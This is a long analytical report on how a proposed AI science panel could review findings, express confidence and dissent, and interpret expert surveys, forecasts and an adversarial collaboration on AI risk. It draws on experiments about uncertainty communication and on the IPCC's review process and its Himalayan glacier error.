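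Both of the trials that added specialists also added an extra reviewer, so some of the effect may have come from the extra attention rather than expertise. No trial here compared assigned reviewers with the same number of volunteers who chose their own pages, so the case for assigning reviewers rests partly on arithmetic. Assigning them also takes work, since the BMJ editors sometimes had to invite about ten specialists before one agreed. Research networks could shorten that search by naming people for particular claims, such as an agricultural economist for a sentence about crop yields.

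A panel would still need an open call for comments, because it can't assign reviewers to a subject it doesn't know it has left out. It could run the call first, add the missing subjects, and then send each main claim, with the studies cited for it, to at least two named people who work with different data or methods.

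## Experiments on how readers understand confidence and disagreement

Even a carefully reviewed finding can mislead readers who misjudge how sure the panel is of it. Some organisations try to prevent this with confidence language, a set of fixed words or number ranges used to show how strong the evidence for a finding is. Psychologists have tested whether people understand the climate panel's version. Other experiments test whether a scientific body loses trust or support when it admits uncertainty or disagreement.

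### The climate panel's two scales

The climate panel's current rules date from 2010, when Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out two scales. The first gives words for probabilities:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
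| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Some of the ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". "About as likely as not" means that the evidence supports a probability near one half, and authors must not use it to say that they don't know.

The second scale runs from "very low" to "very high" confidence, which is not a probability. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both, but no formula sets the level, so authors use their judgement.

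A fair die has a 67% chance of landing on four or less. That outcome is "likely", with very high confidence, because people understand dice well. Suppose a panel's members estimate a 70% chance that AI will reduce entry-level hiring in some country by 2030, and their only evidence is two small surveys with conflicting results. That outcome is also "likely", but with low confidence. More study of the die would not change the 67% figure, but one good new study of hiring could move the panel's estimate to 40%.

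The 2010 rules discourage authors from writing the second kind of sentence. Authors should normally state a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and can then omit the confidence level. With weaker evidence, they would usually drop "likely" and report "low confidence" or "limited evidence, low agreement". A reader who does not know this convention cannot tell that "likely" on its own implies high confidence.

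A confidence level also may not show why the authors are unsure. They might give "medium confidence" both to a finding based on a few studies that all agree and to one based on many good studies that conflict. A government might pay for more research in the first case but would want to hear both sides in the second. An AI panel could avoid this confusion by always printing the ratings for evidence and agreement. Even then, the agreement rating would not show how many of the panel's own members dissent. The climate panel's previous guidance defined agreement as the level of concurrence in the literature.

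*Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three of the climate panel's special reports, notes criticism that authors had applied the panel's confidence and likelihood language inconsistently and that the distinctions between the two scales were unclear.

### How readers interpret the probability words

In 2014 the psychologist David Budescu and three colleagues published a test of the climate panel's probability words in 24 countries and 17 languages. Almost 11,000 people read eight sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probability each one conveyed. In every sample, readers took the words to mean something closer to 50% than the panel had intended (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Most people put "very likely" at around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works.

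Such a misreading matters most near the ends of the scale. If a panel describes a harm with a 95% chance as "very likely" and a reader takes that to mean 70%, the reader will think the chance of avoiding the harm is 30% instead of 5%.

The researchers also tested whether printing numbers beside the words would help. One randomly chosen group saw the sentences as the climate panel prints them, along with its table of terms. The other group saw the numbers every time the words appeared, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The numbers raised the share of estimates within the official range from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely". For "unlikely" and "likely", the share rose from just under 40% to between 43% and 48%.

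Printing the numbers helped considerably, but more than half of the estimates were still outside the official ranges. Some participants may have given their own view of the climate instead of what the authors meant, and clearer notation would not change that.

The numbers also made readers' interpretations more similar across languages. This would help a panel with readers worldwide, because translation adds errors. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the official meanings than British readers' were, and varied more from reader to reader.

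Budescu would also change the ranges to fit ordinary usage. He and other colleagues based new cut-offs on what Americans said the words meant to them. When they applied these to Australian and British readers, about 40% of the estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones. Budescu also recommends ranges that do not overlap, and would let authors narrow them where the evidence allows, as in "likely (65%–75%)". New definitions would give the same word different meanings in the climate panel's old and new reports, which is less of a problem for a panel that is just starting.

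The climate panel's authors disagreed about the study. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote one, Shreekant Gupta, who thought the panel should consider the study carefully. Another, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no reason for change, because policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and none had raised a serious objection. The lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood, because people who misunderstand a word usually don't realize it. However, the experiment tested the public, and officials who work with these reports may read them better.

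### Whether stating uncertainty lowers trust

Panels may hesitate to print ranges for fear of looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this concern in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, India's tigers or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Participants then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who wrote the report.

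| What readers saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure and a vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically significant difference to either kind of trust, while the vague sentence lowered both. Across all four online experiments, the vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations. The range lowered it by 0.15 and had no detectable effect on trust in the source. A person who read the number alone would trust it more than a person who read it with the vague sentence about 65% of the time. For the range, this would be about 54%, where 50% would mean no effect.

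Small changes in presentation sometimes affected readers' trust. In the third experiment, "116,000 (±99,000)" significantly lowered trust in the number, but "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)", which gives the same information, did not. This difference may not be reliable, since neither format significantly lowered trust in a later experiment on migration. The word "estimated" did not lower trust, but only because readers did not notice that it signalled uncertainty.

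People who disliked immigration trusted the migration figures less to begin with, but reacted to the stated uncertainty as everyone else did. This is encouraging for a panel that writes about contested subjects. In the BBC test, 1,531 readers of a real news article saw the unemployment rate with or without a range, and the range did not affect their trust in the figure or the statisticians. These readers already trusted the statisticians, so the result might not hold for a less trusted body. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same result with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. A range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source.

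An AI panel therefore has good reason to print a range beside its central estimate rather than say only that the figure is uncertain. However, the ranges in these experiments described statistical uncertainty about present or past facts. A range of 5% to 80% that comes from experts who disagree about the future might lower trust more.

### Telling readers how far scientists agree

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when readers learn that experts agree. The 10,527 participants first guessed what share of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Their average guess was about 12 percentage points below the true figure of 97%. One group then read the true figure, another read it along with the finding that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis, and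 a control group read neither.

The 97% message raised readers' estimates of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations. It had much smaller effects on belief in climate change (0.06), belief that humans caused it (0.10) and worry about it (0.05). The researchers found weak evidence that it did not increase support for public action. People on the political right and people with less trust in climate scientists corrected their estimates at least as much as others, apparently because their first guesses were further off.

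*Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* reports two findings against the objection that participants simply repeated the 97% they had just read. The message reduced misperceptions even if everyone who answered at or near 97% is assumed to have only remembered the figure. Participants who answered exactly 97% also changed their personal beliefs slightly more than the others, which would be odd if they had only memorised a number.

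The message about a crisis had no further effect on worry or support for action. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that readers already had a fairly accurate idea of the 88% figure, or that 88% was too low to persuade them. If the second explanation is right, even a 12% minority weakens a message.

In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) varied scientists' apparent certainty and asked people whether they supported an environmental policy. Even modest dissent reduced support. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, some participants read that 97% of climate scientists agreed and others read that 63% did. Their beliefs shifted with the level of agreement they perceived, and the same happened when the subject was the safety of genetically modified food.

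Dissent lowers support for a policy but news of a consensus does not raise it, possibly because most people already assume broad agreement. Someone who guesses that 85% of experts agree learns little from hearing that the figure is 97%, but may learn a lot from hearing that the experts are divided. The studies asked about different policies, which could also explain the difference.

Readers can learn from a percentage how many experts disagree, but not why. A panel could say that six of its 40 members reject a forecast because it relies on data from one country, and readers might respond to that reason differently than to a bare count. They may also draw conclusions about the experts. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), a survey experiment with 2,545 Americans, examines how consensus messages change both belief in climate change and the credibility of climate scientists.

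### Experiments with AI as the subject

Few experiments have tested how readers respond to agreement among AI experts, and those that exist focus more on AI's benefits than its risks. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which readers learned of a scientific consensus about beneficial uses of AI. The messages led readers to perceive more consensus, which strengthened their favourable beliefs and hope, and so indirectly increased their support for AI research.

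Experiments on AI risk have varied other things, such as the date of a forecast. In UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and BaoBao Zhang told some of 2,440 American adults that AI would cause widespread job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Reading any of these forecasts made people more concerned about unemployment, but earlier dates did not generally cause more concern than later ones. None of the forecasts changed support for policies such as a universal basic income or limits on automation. This resembles the climate result, in which beliefs changed slightly but policy preferences did not. However, each participant saw only one date. A panel whose members disagree about the date would have to show all three, and the experiment did not test how readers would react to that.

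*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment with 635 Chinese adults that compared six sources of information about AI risk, including scientists, governments and AI companies. The experiment measured trust in science before and after, but did not vary whether the experts agreed.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after they attended an event on AI risk at Harvard. Among those with little prior knowledge, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Participants also became more confident on the whole, even those whose estimates did not change. The audience had chosen to attend and there was no control group, so the results are weak evidence about the wider public. Still, the rise in confidence suggests that a panel should be wary of measuring its success by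 how sure its readers feel.

Results from climate research may not carry over to AI. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, mainly because they thought AI research was having unintended consequences. An AI panel may therefore start with less public trust than a climate panel when it reveals a disagreement. But political ideology predicted views of AI much less strongly than views of climate science, so fewer readers may reject a finding for political reasons.

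### The cost of showing dissent and the cost of hiding it

A panel that publishes its disagreements may lose some support for action. If it conceals them and a member or journalist later reveals them, it may lose trust. Researchers have tested the effect of publishing disagreement on support, though mainly on environmental subjects. The effect of later exposure on trust remains largely untested, because the closest experiments concealed uncertainty rather than disagreement among experts.

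In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) showed 328 British adults a government announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked. Some read a version that sounded certain, and others read one that admitted uncertainty. Everyone then read conflicting information. Intention to be vaccinated fell by 0.34 standard deviations more among those who had read the certain version, and their trust in the government also fell more.

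Admitting uncertainty early can make people either more or less willing to accept new advice. In *Randomized controlled trial*, an experiment with hypothetical health recommendations, admitting uncertainty early made people more likely to accept a revised recommendation if they had initially been inclined against it, and less likely if they had been inclined towards it. The experiment measured whether people followed advice, not whether they trusted the adviser.

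Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people hesitant about the COVID-19 vaccine. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians had told them about the disease had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of that group felt that key information was missing. People can be wrong about what changed their minds, and the survey had no comparison group that received fuller information.

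Lost trust is more serious for an AI panel than a fall in support for a policy, because it affects every later report, including findings on which nobody disagrees. A fall in support is a loss to people who want the policy, but a panel that must not prescribe policy has no reason to count it as a failure. If the experts really are divided, readers who become less sure have understood the report correctly. The harm comes when readers overreact, for example by treating three dissenters in a hundred as an even split.

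The panel would also find it hard to keep disagreement hidden. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity, so any of them can give an interview, and AI researchers often state their views in public. This favours showing dissent, but the argument depends on how likely exposure is and how much it would reduce trust. Nobody has measured that loss of trust for a scientific panel. Researchers could measure it by giving one group of readers an agreed text about AI risk and another group the same text with the minority view included. They would then tell some of the first group that the panel had left out the minority view, and ask everyone to rate their trust in the panel's next finding.

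## Surveys and forecasts that measure disagreement among AI experts

Several research groups have asked AI experts for dates and probabilities, and the answers differ greatly. Some of the spread is real disagreement, which an AI panel has to report, and some comes from the wording of the questions.

### The AI Impacts survey

The largest survey dates from October 2023, which is old for this field. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people answered, or 15% of those with working addresses. AI Impacts, the Californian research group behind the survey, had run similar ones in 2016 and 2022.

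In one question, the researchers asked when unaided machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 2022 survey had put the 50% date at 2060. Individual answers ranged from the next few years to hundreds of years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

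Other respondents were asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Their averaged forecast did not give this a 50% chance until 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The researchers could not explain the gap of almost 70 years between the two forecasts. Answers also depended on the format of the question. People who named the year by which the chance would reach 50% put the first milestone 17 years away, compared with 34 years for people who gave the chance for fixed future years.

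Respondents also assigned probabilities, totalling 100%, to five possible long-run effects of such machines on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. The journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) reports that 42% of respondents put this probability below 5%, about 20% between 5% and 10%, and 38% at 10% or more. Most respondents (64%) gave some probability to both extremes, so they did not divide neatly into optimists and pessimists. They disagreed on whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

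Other surveys that Grace and colleagues review asked about similar dangers and got different results.

| Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers, 2019 (524 of 2,652 invited) | Chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad" | Median 2% |
| Language-technology researchers, 2022 (327 of 6,323) | Is it plausible that AI decisions cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war? | 36% agreed, 64% disagreed |
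| AI experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| 88 superforecasters in the same tournament | The same | Median 0.38% |

Superforecasters are people whose past predictions on many subjects were unusually accurate. A panel could use this table to support either "most experts reject the danger" or "experts take the danger seriously", depending on which row it quoted.

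### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, runs a newer project called LEAP that surveys the same people every month. They include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP as a way to map the full range of views.

The eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To qualify as AGI, a commercial AI system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters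 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 80%. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The institute's summary does not include a response rate.

The experts' forecast of an even chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks only 80% likely. Multiplying the forecasts by that 80% gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065.

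The figures for 2039 and 2065 also describe probabilities within the typical forecast, not the share of experts who hold each view. Doubt within each expert's mind and disagreement between experts can produce the same overall forecast:

variance of the pooled forecast = average variance of each expert's own forecast + variance of the experts' central estimates.

If a panel publishes only a pooled range of expert forecasts, readers can't tell whether the experts share the same uncertainty or contradict each other. Suppose each of 40 experts gives a forecast for the arrival of AGI with a mean of 2050 and a standard deviation of 15 years. Their pooled forecast has the same mean and standard deviation. It would also have them if 20 of the experts were certain of 2035 and the other 20 were certain of 2065.

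Another LEAP question comes closer to showing disagreement between people. Panellists assigned probabilities to how much AI will matter by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a "technology of the decade", electricity is a technology of the century and agriculture is one of the millennium. Among experts who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the share who thought "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%, which still left almost half favouring another level.

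Questions about what other people will conclude, like the one on AGI, are easy to misreport. An expert who predicts that 30% of panellists will judge progress to have been rapid is not giving a 30% chance of rapid progress. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found an error involving such a question, and the institute corrected the report.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

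Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to need 27 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar award. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recounts that in the autumn of 2026, about three years after the survey, an AI model took 88 hours to solve one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids.

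Respondents had also expected to wait 22 years for AI that routinely proves theorems good enough for top journals. The AI also had to come up with the theorems itself. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can yet ask powerful questions, so whether AI has reached this milestone depends on how strictly one reads the requirement to come up with the theorems.

The median respondent in 2023 also saw only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. Patel cites figures from the AI company Anthropic, according to which its model Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. That is still short of doing a researcher's whole job, but few people would now defend the 5% estimate.

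LEAP's forecasts have become outdated even faster. In the spring of 2026, panellists predicted the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3 hours among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the independent evaluator METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

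Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the institute's account of when superforecasters expected AI to beat them. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argued that "bullish" was the wrong word and that the full report was more nuanced than the summary. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that the institute announced that July that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

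These forecasts all missed in the same direction, but earlier ones did not. AI Impacts first asked about 18 tasks in 2016, and respondents in 2022 and 2023 expected 15 of them to arrive later than the 2016 respondents had. A panel therefore cannot correct old forecasts by shifting every date in the same direction. It can print the month of each survey beside the result and repeat the important questions shortly before it publishes.

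### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

Surveys record what experts think but seldom why they disagree. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out what divides them. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined such a catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

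Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists in relevant fields. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists. The organisers found them through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement, which takes such risks seriously. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

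| Group | Median risk at the start | Median risk at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Persuasion accounted for little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably did not cause the stalemate. The organisers then looked for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would change people's minds about 2100. Cruxes can show whether two people disagree about the near future or about what comes after it.

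Suppose a concerned expert puts the risk at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. The concerned expert thinks it 60% likely that testers will find a certain dangerous ability in AI by 2030, and would then raise the risk to 35%, or otherwise lower it to 10%. The sceptic thinks the discovery 10% likely, and would move to 5.5% or 0.5%. They are 24 points apart now. They would be 29.5 points apart after the discovery and 9.5 without it. If the chance of discovery is 35%, halfway between their estimates, the expected gap is

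0.35 × 29.5 + 0.65 × 9.5 = 16.5 points.

Waiting until 2030 would, on average, remove almost a third of the 24-point gap between the two experts, because much of their disagreement is about what testers will find. If both had given the discovery a 35% chance, their disagreement would be about the long run, and the expected gap would stay at 24 points. This assumes that the concerned expert would remain the more worried of the two whether or not testers made the discovery.

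The real participants were much more like the second pair than the first. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself independently and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Popular topics of debate, such as AI's economic effects in the next few years, were not strong cruxes.

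The camps also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. Asked how likely it was that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, the median sceptic said 90% and the median concerned participant said 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond that, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median estimate of the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

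The two groups' forecasts were closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would do severe harm within a thousand years, counting extinction, a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI would do great harm was therefore about when it would happen.

The groups based these forecasts on different starting assumptions. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group began from the fact that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people mainly treat such a change as a sign of new information, but being swayed by peers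 also means that a group's members may not be thinking independently.

The project cannot show how common either view is, because the organisers chose people for their disagreement. It also cannot separate the effect of expertise from that of selection, since the concerned specialists came through networks of people already worried about AI. But a panel can use it to sort its own disputes. If members expect different test results, the panel can name the test and return to the question next year. Another year of evidence will probably not help when members expect the same results and still disagree about 2100, so the panel should then publish each view with its assumptions.

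### The range of views in late 2026

Forecasts have since changed, but well-informed people still disagree widely. Earlier in 2026, Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, would have said superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. By November, Patel expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. A reader who uses AI daily at work objected that they saw no sign of this there. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel agreed that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness.

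Later that month Patel brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, traces their main disagreement to whether AI can speed up AI research without more computing power or data from the real world. If it can, each improvement helps produce the next, and ten years of progress might happen in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes the view of Christiano, another researcher, as closer to Kokotajlo's.

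| Who, and when | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | The same | Over 50% before 2029 |
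| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, if nothing slows development |

The rows concern different events, so differences between them do not necessarily show disagreement. The LEAP experts also answered before the autumn's results in mathematics, and some have probably moved their dates earlier since then. The podcast guests are not a random sample, so their answers show a range of opinion but not how many people hold each view.

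Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed more than Patel had expected. Both thought society urgently needs a plan, whichever forecast is right. Some sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had also called a 1% risk unacceptably high. If a panel reports only how far apart experts' forecast dates are, governments may wrongly conclude that the experts also disagree about whether the matter is serious.

### Who is missing from the samples

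The AI Impacts survey drew thousands of replies, but 85% of the people invited did not respond. Of those who did, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If none of the nonrespondents shared that view, the figure for everyone invited would be about 6%, and if all of them did, it would be about 91%. Only evidence about the nonrespondents can narrow that range.

Grace and colleagues checked for response bias by comparing 369 people who answered their survey with 589 who did not. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Most of these traits were only weakly related to people's forecasts, which makes a large bias less likely. Few respondents had a strong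 prior interest in the topic, since only 7.6% had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports the 2019 survey, found a similar pattern. The survey's respondents had less-cited work and were more likely to be academics than non-respondents, and 91% of them were men, compared with 89% of non-respondents.

Comparisons of this sort miss people who were never invited. In the 2023 survey, 1,609 of the people who answered the question about human-level machines can be sorted by where they took their first degree: 624 in Asia, 499 in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 everywhere else. Africa and Latin America together therefore supplied under 5% of these answers. Region can matter, because respondents who had studied in Asia expected human-level machines 11 years earlier than the others did. The survey had too few respondents from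 Africa and Latin America to show whether researchers there also think differently.

All six venues publish in English, so researchers who write only in Chinese, Spanish or Arabic could not be invited. The same was true of economists, teachers and doctors who study the effects of AI but do not publish at AI conferences. LEAP includes more disciplines, though several of its questions concern effects on the United States. An intergovernmental panel could fill some of these gaps by asking regional networks and academies to put translations of the same questions to their own members.

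Gaps in the range of employers represented are harder to fill. Staff at the leading AI companies see models and results that nobody else does, which could make their forecasts better informed. But they also have money and reputations at stake, and may not be free to explain their reasons. A panel could report their answers separately, as long as the group is large enough to keep individuals anonymous.

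### Measuring opinion without settling who is right

A panel can learn from a good survey how many experts hold each view, whether the groups differ and whether opinion is moving, but not which view is correct. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that when answers differ this much, only a few can be close to the truth. Surveying more people does not solve this problem. The range around the average forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people had answered, not because they had come to agree.

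Weighting experts by their past accuracy would not resolve the disagreement either. Sceptics and concerned experts can make similar predictions for 2030 and still differ two-hundredfold about 2100, so accuracy on the 2030 predictions is weak evidence of who is right about 2100. Even a large majority among experts on a long-run danger would mostly show which assumptions are common in the field, and the panel should describe it that way.

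## What the climate panel's records show about worldwide review

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) asks scientists around the world to criticise its drafts and publishes their comments with the authors' replies, so anyone can trace an objection from the reviewer to the final text. Unlike the planted-error trials, these records come from real assessments, but nobody knows how many errors the drafts contained.

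### How the climate panel drafts and reviews a report

The panel has three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it. IPCC (2013) sets out how each group prepares a report:

1. Invited experts, some of them from governments, draft an outline, and the member governments agree on it.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The scientists who lead the working group choose among them and can add others. They must aim for a range of views and regions, a balance of men and women, and a mix of newcomers and experienced authors.
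3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment.
4. The authors send a revised draft to experts and governments, who have at least eight weeks.
5. The authors revise again. Governments comment in writing on the summary for policymakers before they approve it line by line.

*Peer Review* (2022), a chapter by one of the 2021 report's authors, explains that the climate panel accepts everyone who registers to review a draft unless they show no relevant qualification. Authors must reply to every comment and give a reason if they reject it.

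Two to four review editors for each chapter check that the authors properly consider all substantive comments. The panel created this role in 1999, after critics falsely accused it of breaking its own rules in an earlier report. Review editors must also make sure that the text reflects genuine controversies, and that an annex describes any significant scientific differences that remain. However, the authors have the final say on their chapter. Once the report is final, the panel puts the drafts, comments and replies online.

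The 2021 report on physical science had 234 authors from 66 countries, according to Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC AR6 made easy*. It drew on more than 14,000 publications, and Chavelli, in *Review of the references of the WG1 contribution to the AR6*, counted 13,487 different works in its reference lists. The IPCC lists 1,891 expert reviewers and 47 governments. Together they sent 78,007 comments, about 333 for each author, with 23,462 on the first draft, 51,387 on the second and 3,158 in a final round. The other two working groups' reports, published in 2022, drew 62,418 and 59,212 comments.

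### How the Himalayan glacier error survived review

In 2007 the panel's report on impacts rated the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" as "very high". In the next sentence, it projected that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The two sentences contradicted each other, and the glaciers actually covered only about 33,000 square kilometres.

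The report cited a 2005 publication by the conservation group WWF. *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* (Cogley et al., 2010), a letter to *Science*, traced the claim through that publication to a 1999 news story about an unpublished study, which gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance. The area figures apparently came from a 1996 paper that covered all glaciers outside the polar regions and gave the year as 2350.

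Yale Climate Connections (2010) found a closer match in a 1999 article in *Down to Earth*, an Indian environmental magazine. The article contained almost the same two sentences, including the year 2035. It also had a table that divided one glacier's retreat of 2,840 metres by 21 years instead of 121, and the panel's report repeated the mistake. The WWF publication gave the correct rate, so the panel's authors probably copied the magazine and someone added the WWF reference later.

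Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft, and none of them criticised the claim. The second draft drew several objections.

| Who objected | Objection | Authors' reply | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Saltz, Ben-Gurion University | The glaciers cannot disappear and still cover 100,000 square kilometres | They had missed this | None |
| Hayley Fowler, Newcastle University | Some large glaciers in the western Himalaya seem to be growing | They could not get hold of the papers she suggested | None |
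| Government of Japan | Questioned the stated probability | They had made appropriate revisions | They added "likely" to the second sentence |
| Government of India, on the draft summary | The conclusion needs a reference or should go | They had removed the boxes and shortened the text | It stayed in the chapter |

The section received 16 of the 671 comments on the second draft of the Asia chapter. The authors replied to eight of the 16 that they had made revisions, but in five of those cases the final text was unchanged. Georg Kaser, a glacier expert who was writing for the physical science report, says he also warned the panel in 2006. RealClimate (2010) pointed out that his working group had produced a sound 45-page chapter on glaciers, snow and ice, but the Asia chapter did not rely on it.

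Reviewers had therefore noticed the problem, and Saltz didn't need to know anything about glaciers to spot it. But neither the authors nor the review editors then made sure that the text changed. Planted-error trials don't measure this follow-up, because they end once reviewers submit their reports. An AI panel could guard against the same failure by having someone other than the authors check each promised revision against the new text.

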